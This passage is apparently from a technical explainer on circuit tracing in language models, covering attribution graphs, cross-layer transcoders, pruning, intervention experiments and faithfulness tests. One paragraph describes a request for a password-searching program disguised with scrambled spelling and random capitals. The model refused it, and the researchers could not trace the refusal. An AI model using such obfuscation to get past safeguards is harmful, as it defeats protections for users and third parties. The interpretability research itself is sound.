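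The second change is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. Normalisation divides the vector in the residual stream by a number that depends on the vector's size before each layer uses it. The local replacement model keeps the attention weights and divisors recorded from the original model, even if researchers later change a feature. With these values fixed, attention and normalisation only multiply by constants and add, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Researchers can therefore split the input to any feature exactly into contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors, which become the arrows of an attribution graph.

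The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the CLT has learned the model's mechanisms. Even a CLT with random weights would match exactly, because its error terms would correct whatever its features got wrong.

The two models can produce different outputs as soon as something changes. Suppose an MLP layer's output in some direction is 10 and the features reproduce 7 of it, so the error term is 3. Researchers then switch off an earlier feature, and the original layer's output falls to 4 and the CLT's approximation to 5. The error term is still 3, so the local replacement model produces 8, twice the true value.

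A CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have the wrong mechanism, because two different functions can agree on every example in a dataset and disagree elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues hope to make this less likely by training on varied text and requiring the CLT to reproduce every layer's output rather than just the final answer. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether the CLT's mechanism matches the original model's, and they test it by changing features in the original model.

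Error nodes also limit what researchers can trace. An error node affects later features, but the graph doesn't show what caused it, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for safety research because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

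### Shorter paths and a hidden chain

The main advantage of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) over per-layer transcoders is shorter circuits. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of steps from an input token to the output, giving more weight to paths with more influence. With 10 million features of each kind, the average was 3.7 steps for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for the CLT.

Much of the difference comes from repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", the per-layer graph includes a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduces this path to Copenhagen features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. This is easier to read and makes tracing more reliable, because a long chain breaks if a per-layer transcoder fails to learn one of its features.

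However, in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, after which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph leaves this out. If the original model also has this interaction, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer, because it credits early features with computation that the model does over many layers. The per-layer graph is also an approximation, so it may be wrong too.

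In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used CLTs to study a task from the ACDC tests, in which GPT-2 completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire found interpretable features that help with the task, such as one that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and that promotes larger numbers. Earlier researchers had described a somewhat different mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2. Goodfire regards the result as support for CLTs, but also as a hint that they may divide up a computation differently from other methods.

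*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, compared several designs. Its main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back through features to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically.

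They also tried a skip transcoder, an alternative that needs less compute and adds a direct linear connection from the MLP layer's input to its output. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. They also trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Matching the original's outputs more closely therefore doesn't always produce a more complete circuit.

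### What open transcoders cover and cost

Researchers outside the large companies can now use this method on small open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a free software library that finds circuits with either kind of transcoder. When they published it, per-layer transcoders were available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and CLTs were available for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. (The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

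Using a transcoder takes much less compute than training one. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk until they are needed. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, a 2026 paper on how early small models commit to an answer, reports experiments on a single 16 GB GPU, using cross-layer transcoders with about 426,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and 524,000 for Llama 3.2 1B. People who don't write code can trace circuits on the website Neuronpedia.

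CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have many decoder vectors. In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released *CLT-Forge*, a library for training CLTs, labelling their features automatically and tracing circuits. They used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The table compares this run with Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for two Gemma models.

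| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (actual) | 1.05 million | 0.3 billion | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The Llama run took about two-thirds of the time estimated for Gemma 2 2B, even though it used a smaller model, about half the features and less than a third of the tokens. The estimates may therefore be optimistic for a typical research group. The computing required also appears to rise steeply with size, since the larger Gemma run is estimated to need about 18 times as much as the smaller one.

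Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing. Training needs activations from every layer, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing them for a billion tokens from a Llama model of this size takes more than 130 TB. Draye and colleagues cut the storage for their run from about 20 TB to 4 TB by compressing the activations and recording them at lower precision.

Another option is to calculate the activations during training and discard them immediately. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does this in a library that Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, recommends for people with few GPUs. The drawback is that the training data is no longer shuffled. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained without shuffling were significantly worse, but Lindsey and colleagues found that shuffling made little difference to the final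 result.

Draye and colleagues report that their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs and have a replacement score of about 0.8. They describe their library as the first open-source one that can train a CLT on a billion-parameter model, although they also mention EleutherAI's earlier library for large-scale training.

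Open per-layer transcoders have since become available for considerably larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used them on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The cross-layer transcoders it used were still those for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

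## The attribution graph and what its arrows mean

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model computes its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Arrows in | Arrows out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
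| Error | The part of one MLP layer's output, at one position, that the features fail to reproduce | No | Yes |
| Output | One possible next token | Yes | No |

A feature has one node for each position where it is active, so a feature active at three positions has three nodes. There are only a few output nodes. In the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues, these represent the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer tokens already make up 95% of the probability. Users can also trace the difference between two logits, for example to find out why a model predicted "Sacramento" rather than "Albany".

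### How strong an arrow is

Each arrow has a number, its edge weight, which is the amount the source contributes directly to the target. If the source is a feature, the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is what each unit of that activation adds to the target. To calculate $w_{s\to t}$, researchers take what the source writes, follow it to the target's position, and measure how well it matches what the target reads:

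$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot \left(J_\ell\, d_s^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. A feature in layer 3 can affect one in layer 6 by writing to layers 3, 4 and 5, and a single arrow combines all three effects.

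The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up every route from the source's position to the target's. A vector that stays in the residual stream at its own position passes unchanged, apart from normalisation. When an attention head moves a vector to another position, it multiplies the vector by the attention weight and by the head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. None of these routes passes through another feature, so when one feature affects another through a third, the graph shows the effect as a path of two arrows.

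Token and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so researchers trace the token's embedding or the error vector to the target. They treat output nodes like target features, but use the vector that scores the output token in place of the encoder vector.

The local replacement model holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so these contributions add up exactly. Suppose the residual stream contains 3 from one source and 1 from another, and normalisation divides by their total. The target receives 0.75 and 0.25. If the first source doubles to 6, the target receives 0.86 and 0.14, so the second source's contribution falls even though that source hasn't changed. With the divisor fixed at 4, the target receives 1.5 and 0.25, so changing the first source doesn't affect the second's contribution. Fixing the attention weights prevents the same problem for information that moves between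 positions.

The sum of a feature's incoming arrows is therefore its preactivation $h_t$, the value it has before JumpReLU applies the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The activation doesn't divide up this neatly, because the threshold is applied to the preactivation first. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generating model, points out that the preactivation is also informative when a feature is inactive, so a researcher can ask what kept the feature below its threshold.

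One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming arrows, and the total computation grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced arrows into only the 7,500 most influential features of each prompt. This took a few seconds for a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### From arrows to total influence

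A single arrow can understate how much a node matters. In an invented example, a token, E, contributes 4 to a feature, F1, which has no other input. If 4 is above F1's threshold, F1's activation is also 4. Each unit of F1's activation adds 0.75 to a second feature, F2, and 0.5 to the output, so F1's arrows to them have weights of 3 and 2. An error node contributes 1 to F2, which brings F2's activation to 4. Each unit of F2's activation adds 1.5 to the output, so F2's arrow to the output has a weight of 6. The output's logit is 2 + 6 = 8.

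F2's arrow to the output is three times as strong as F1's, but most of F2's activation comes from F1. To account for this, researchers divide each arrow's strength by the total strength of the arrows entering its target, which gives the share of the target's input that the arrow supplies. F1 gets all its input from E. F2 gets 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from the error node, and the output gets 0.25 from F1 and 0.75 from F2. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

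| Node | Direct share | Through other nodes | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.8125 |
| Error | 0 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| E | 0 | 1 × 0.8125 = 0.8125 | 0.8125 |

F1 has more influence than F2. Switching F1 off confirms the figure. The output loses F1's direct contribution of 2, and F2's activation falls from 4 to 1, so F2 contributes 1.5 instead of 6. The logit drops from 8 to 1.5, a loss of 6.5, or 0.8125 of its original value. This assumes that F2's threshold is below 1. If it were higher, F2 would switch off and the logit would fall to 0, so influence can be an inaccurate measure of the effect of large changes, even inside the local replacement model.

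For a real graph, a computer does the same calculation with a matrix. Let $A$ now be the table of normalised shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-arrow paths, $A^3$ gives that of three-arrow paths, and so on. Total influence is the sum

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum always ends, because arrows never lead back to an earlier node. In the example it ends at $A^3$, since the longest path, from E through F1 and F2 to the output, has three arrows. If a graph has several output nodes, researchers average their rows of $B$, weighted by the probability of each token.

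Real graphs also have negative arrows, from features that make another feature or an output less likely. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values before normalising (or set negative arrows to zero). With absolute values, a third feature that contributed −8 to the output in the example would bring the logit to 0 and have half the direct influence. A node with high influence therefore matters to the output, but may support or oppose the answer.

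### How much of the computation the features explain

In the example, every path back from the output ends at either E or the error node, so the influences of these two nodes, 0.8125 and 0.1875, add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens, which is 0.81 here.

A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes given more weight. F1 and the output receive nothing directly from errors, while F2 gets a quarter of its input from one. If the output has a weight of 1, the average is 0.93. This is higher than the replacement score because the output gets full credit for its input from F2, although part of F2's own activity is unexplained.

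Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for two graphs of the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the other uses per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case.

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

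The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors supply about the same share of each node's input in both graphs. The replacement scores probably differ because per-layer paths are longer. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence, but a four-step path keeps only 41%.

One prompt isn't enough to judge the size of this advantage, but on average over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than any other change in method. Adding features helped a lot too, with diminishing returns.

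Scores for different kinds of prompt may not be comparable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* measured both scores on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using features from a type of sparse autoencoder, and both increased with conversation length. The cause is unknown, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features. The scores also don't measure whether anyone understands the features, so a path made entirely of features that no one can label counts as fully explained.

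### Pruning the graph

About a hundred features are active at each token position, so the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Researchers need to remove most of them before they can read it.

Dunefsky and colleagues, whose method Ameisen and colleagues extended, built paths one step at a time. They calculated every possible extension of the paths they had, kept a fixed number of the strongest, and repeated this. The drawback is that the search can discard a node whose influence is spread over many weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence over all paths first and then prune in two stages:

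1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep those at the top until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Multiply each remaining arrow's share of its target's input by the target's influence. Keep the highest-scoring arrows until they account for 98% of the total.

This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths in a graph of manageable size. Each path adds to the influence of every node it passes through, so the influences in the invented example add up to 2.56, and the 80% is not the share of the answer that the graph explains.

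To measure what is lost in pruning, Ameisen and colleagues recalculate the completeness score, treating every removed node as an error. They do this for the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

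Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by another 0.12, more than four times as much per node removed. The default of 55 nodes therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for this prompt, but it still leaves out a considerable part of the computation. Graphs for other prompts often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after pruning.

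### Reading the graph of an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They invented the group, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. Because "DAG" is a single token for this model, it has to get all three letters right in one step.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on each word have arrows to features at the last position that promote the word's initial in the right place. For example, "Digital" leads to features for an acronym that continues with D, and "Analytics" leads to a feature for an A in second place. These arrows cross token positions, so attention heads must carry the information. Later features combine the letters. One promotes "DA" followed by any letter, another promotes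 "DAG", and both are in layer 13 or later.

Each word's features also have an arrow straight to the output, which shows the part of their effect that attention heads pass on without going through any later feature. Two other groups of features support the answer. One represents being inside an acronym, and the other represents an acronym that starts with N. They matter because the model has to detect that an acronym is due and that its first letter is already there.

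"National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads look, which the graph takes as given.

The paper's diagram is much simpler than the pruned graph because each box is a supernode, a group of features with the same role. For instance, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters here, and all three have arrows to the same later nodes.

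The researchers checked the diagram in the original model by setting the features in one box to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing a word's features in this way weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the arrows. Suppressing the feature for A in second place barely changed the answer at this strength, but did change it at five times the strength. That box contains only one feature, while the box for D contains six.

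The scores from the previous tables don't apply to diagrams like this. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour a hand-made diagram explains, because such diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features. The three paths are their interpretation of the graph, and other features on the same prompt also contribute to "DAG".

### Weights that hold across prompts

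An attribution graph applies to a single prompt. If "Digital" appeared in another text, its features could have different activations, and the attention heads might not carry the features' output to the same place. Researchers would like a map of connections that holds for every text.

The connection that two features at the same position have through the residual stream does have a fixed strength, called the virtual weight. For a CLT, it combines the source's decoder vectors for every layer before the target:

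$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}$$

Virtual weights leave out whatever travels through attention heads, because that part changes with the attention pattern.

The problem with virtual weights is interference. The directions of a CLT's millions of features overlap in the residual stream, so almost every feature has a non-zero virtual weight to almost every later one. Most of these connections have no effect. A feature for tennis scores might happen to have a large weight to one for Korean contracts, but if the two are never active on the same token, the connection never helps activate the second.

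Large virtual weights aren't necessarily meaningful. Even among the largest one in a million, a substantial proportion of the positive connections that Ameisen and colleagues examined linked features that were never active together in their text sample. The sample could have missed rare texts on which those connections matter, so this suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

One remedy is to adjust each weight by how active the source is when the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

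$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting tokens more heavily where the target is more active. A virtual weight of 5 between two features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 1 becomes 2 if the source's activation averages 2 when the target is active.

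Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. When the researchers ranked its connections by TWERA instead, many more made sense, and a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top.

TWERA also has faults. It gives some connections with a tiny virtual weight a high score just because their features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a score of 0 however important it is.

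Another remedy is to study only the features active on one kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the virtual weights among features active on two-number addition problems. Features for adding 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, for example, promote numbers that end in 5. Outside such narrow areas, they found global connections difficult to understand. Combining the graphs of many prompts might be an alternative, but Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to turn several circuits into one coherent mechanism for a task.

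### Tracing a circuit with open tools

People outside Anthropic have been able to make attribution graphs since May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer and a version of it on Neuronpedia, and states that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

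On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and gets a graph within seconds. Clicking a node shows its strongest incoming and outgoing arrows and, if the node is a feature, the texts that activate it most. The user can pin the nodes that seem important, group them into supernodes, change the pruning thresholds and share the result as a link. Researchers who use other models or methods can upload their own graphs.

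The library gives more control to people who write code, and it supports more models. Hanna and colleagues now list a CLT for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, much larger than the other models with open CLTs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can also make graphs with attention nodes for a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

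The labels on the site can be unreliable because a language model writes them. One labelling method described a feature in Gemma 2 2B as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin's newer method, which also uses the tokens that a feature promotes, labels the same feature "cities". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels too, but generally found human ones more reliable. Checking labels and grouping features by hand takes much longer than making the graph.

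Both tools also let users change features and see what the model does. Hanna and colleagues traced the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") in Gemma 2 2B and found one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. The model normally continued in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout the text, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

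## Testing whether a traced circuit is the model's own

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so each arrow in it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The two models' matching outputs can't confirm that hypothesis, because the error terms guarantee the match. To test an arrow, researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

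### Inhibiting, activating and swapping features

Inhibiting a feature that is active on the prompt tests whether the output depends on it. Activating an inactive feature tests whether it can produce an effect there. Researchers can also do both at once to swap one concept for another. This is a stricter test, because the swap should produce a particular new answer rather than just disrupt the original one.

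Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and when they activated a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often used values well above its usual range. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if a CLT has learned only some of the directions in which a model represents Texas, switching those off leaves the rest in place. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

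With cross-layer features, it is also easy to count an effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model the output of layer 3 partly results from the output of layer 2. If researchers add the feature's decoder vectors to both layers during an ordinary run, they change layer 3 once directly and again through layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

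1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature had its new activation.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, so that a change in one layer can't affect the next.
4. Run the rest of the model from the end of the range. Later MLP layers respond as usual, but the attention patterns stay as recorded.
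5. Compare the later features and the output with those of the unmodified run.

An intervention can appear to have less effect than it should if the range extends too far. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Those later features can respond if the range stops before layer 13, but not if it extends past them.

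Some results of constrained patching are certain before anyone runs the experiment. Suppose a graph shows that feature A in layer 1 excites feature B in layer 4, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of some word. To calculate the arrow from A to B, researchers combined A's decoder vectors for layers 1 to 3 with B's encoder vector, keeping attention fixed. If they now inhibit A over layers 1 to 3, again with attention fixed, they remove the same decoder vectors and measure the result with the same encoder vector. B has to fall because the experiment repeats the calculation. The effects on C and the word are more informative because the original model's own MLP layers produce them.

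The expected effect on C can fail to appear because mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh it, or because the path through B may not exist in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Outputs are easy to interpret, and constrained patching doesn't determine them in advance.

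Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond to one another. This captures more of an intervention's effect, but the activity passes through the CLT again at every step, so the CLT's errors accumulate. When researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, neither procedure tests why the model attends where it does.

### From Dallas to Austin

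Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have just learned from similar sentences in training that "Austin" comes next. The Kobe Bryant experiment left the same question unanswered.

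The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt has two branches that meet at the answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin", partly through direct arrows and partly by activating a group of "say Austin" features. A shortcut arrow also runs straight from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features without passing through Texas. The graph therefore contains both possible explanations, the two-step inference and the learned association.

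The researchers labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They then inhibited one supernode at a time.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. Haiku then answered with the capitals of other states. The fall in the Texas features may have been more or less guaranteed, so the new answers are the better evidence. They count against the idea that Haiku had memorised the sentence and its ending as a single unit. If it had, we would have no reason to expect another state's capital when the information about Dallas was missing.

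Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" did the reverse, weakening the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features while leaving the Texas features about the same. Haiku's representation of Texas therefore doesn't depend on the question being about capitals, and the two branches are separate. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features themselves, Haiku completed the sentence with words that aren't capitals. So the Texas features alone aren't enough to produce "Austin", even though it is a well-known Texan city.

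None of these experiments shows that the Texas features contribute to the answer. Inhibiting the Dallas features disturbs both the route through Texas and the shortcut, so Haiku might use only the shortcut and represent Texas as a side effect. To test the Texas route separately, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". Its graph has the same shape, with Oakland features leading to California features and then to "say Sacramento" features. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

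In this experiment, "Dallas" was still in the prompt and the researchers had not touched the shortcut, so Haiku should still have answered "Austin" if it had relied on the shortcut alone. General damage to the model can't explain the result either, because it might make Haiku lose the right answer but wouldn't make it give the capital of the one state whose features the researchers had activated. The swap also suggests that the second step isn't specific to Texas, since the same later machinery could find the capital of California.

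However, the swap doesn't show that the shortcut is inactive, or how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes. A strong enough signal for California could override a shortcut that normally matters. Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with features for other places, and had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer when the place wasn't a U.S. state. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism that handles this prompt.

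The Dallas example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but weaker evidence about how often it does.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

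Case studies can't show how reliable the arrows are in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested large numbers of features. On a sample of 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much every later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each feature over the later ones, counting all the paths between them.

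The Spearman correlation between the pairs' influence and their effects was 0.72. This measure compares rankings. It would be 1 if pairs with more influence always showed larger effects, and about 0 if the two were unrelated. In the plotted examples, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

A correlation of 0.72 is a good result for a method that could have failed completely, but it deserves less weight because the researchers used constrained patching over a short range of layers, starting at the feature they had switched off. This nearly guarantees direct effects on nearby features. The graphs are probably less accurate about effects that pass through several other features.

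Another test measured how much switching off each feature changed the model's output. A feature's total influence on the output predicted this change better than the strength of its direct arrow to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports pruning graphs by influence.

A tougher test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models, such as altering one early feature, and recorded its effect on the activity in each later layer. They then compared the effects in the two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

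One layer after the change, the similarity was about 0.8, although it was closer to 0.6 for some layers and kinds of change. It fell further with every layer as errors built up. The size of the differences was even less accurate than their direction. The researchers suspect fixed normalisation is the cause, because in the original model the divisor grows with the residual stream and dampens the change.

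Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction errors, but they were slightly less faithful in the direction of these effects and considerably less faithful in their size. A CLT that reproduces a model's activity more closely therefore doesn't necessarily represent the model's mechanism more accurately. Per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as CLTs in direction.

The Dallas experiments could succeed despite these results partly because the case studies test the graph much less strictly. The researchers changed whole groups of features, often by a large amount, and usually checked only whether later groups rose or fell. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph could pass such a test even if most of its edge weights were inaccurate. The experiments therefore support statements like "the Dallas features activate the Texas features", but they don't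 confirm the exact weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that an ideal method would predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness became a concern when researchers switched from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a model's activity contains, and several different descriptions of the same activity can be correct. A transcoder replaces part of the model's computation, so it can match the output of that part on every example and still compute it differently from the model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, where many different algorithms produce the same result.

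Olah points out that a transcoder can't differ very much from the original model, because it has to match the model after every layer. Two sorting algorithms that had the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But he gives a small example in which a transcoder goes wrong despite this constraint.

The original model in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It handles every number separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Most of the transcoder's training data is random, and on such data the transcoder learns the same mechanism. Olah then repeated one list in the data, three 1s followed by 0s. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises the whole list and writes out the whole answer.

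For the repeated list, the original mechanism needs three active features, one for each 1, while the memorised version needs only the extra feature. Training penalises every active feature, so memorising reduces the penalty. In Olah's tests, combining more repetition with a stronger penalty produced more memorisation. The original model had memorised nothing, so a researcher who read the transcoder's features would wrongly conclude that it had.

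The error becomes visible when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature computes the sum of the first three numbers minus 2 and writes the result in all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original model returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the extra feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each output in the transcoder depends on all three inputs instead of just one, as in the original model.

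The Jacobian of a layer is a table that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it reveals this kind of difference. Olah added a penalty to the training for any gap between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Calculating it in full would take an enormous amount of computation, but it can be estimated quickly during training by checking how both layers respond to small changes in random directions. With the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted.

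Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. He also doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model stores concepts in superposition, its neurons respond to small changes in ways unrelated to the concept present, and a perfect match would copy this interference too.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies a similar measure to six open transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It compares the Jacobians of the original layers with those of the transcoders and those of a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. The paper reports that in late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The result covers per-layer transcoders and very small changes, so it doesn't settle how faithful a CLT is under large interventions. But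 it suggests that Olah's concern applies to real models.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder leaves out

Memorisation can affect any transcoder, but CLTs have another weakness, because an early feature can write directly to a late layer and skip whatever the model does in between. Ameisen and colleagues raised this possibility themselves with the Copenhagen example, in which the CLT graph omits an interaction that the per-layer graph shows.

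*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a model whose mechanism is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

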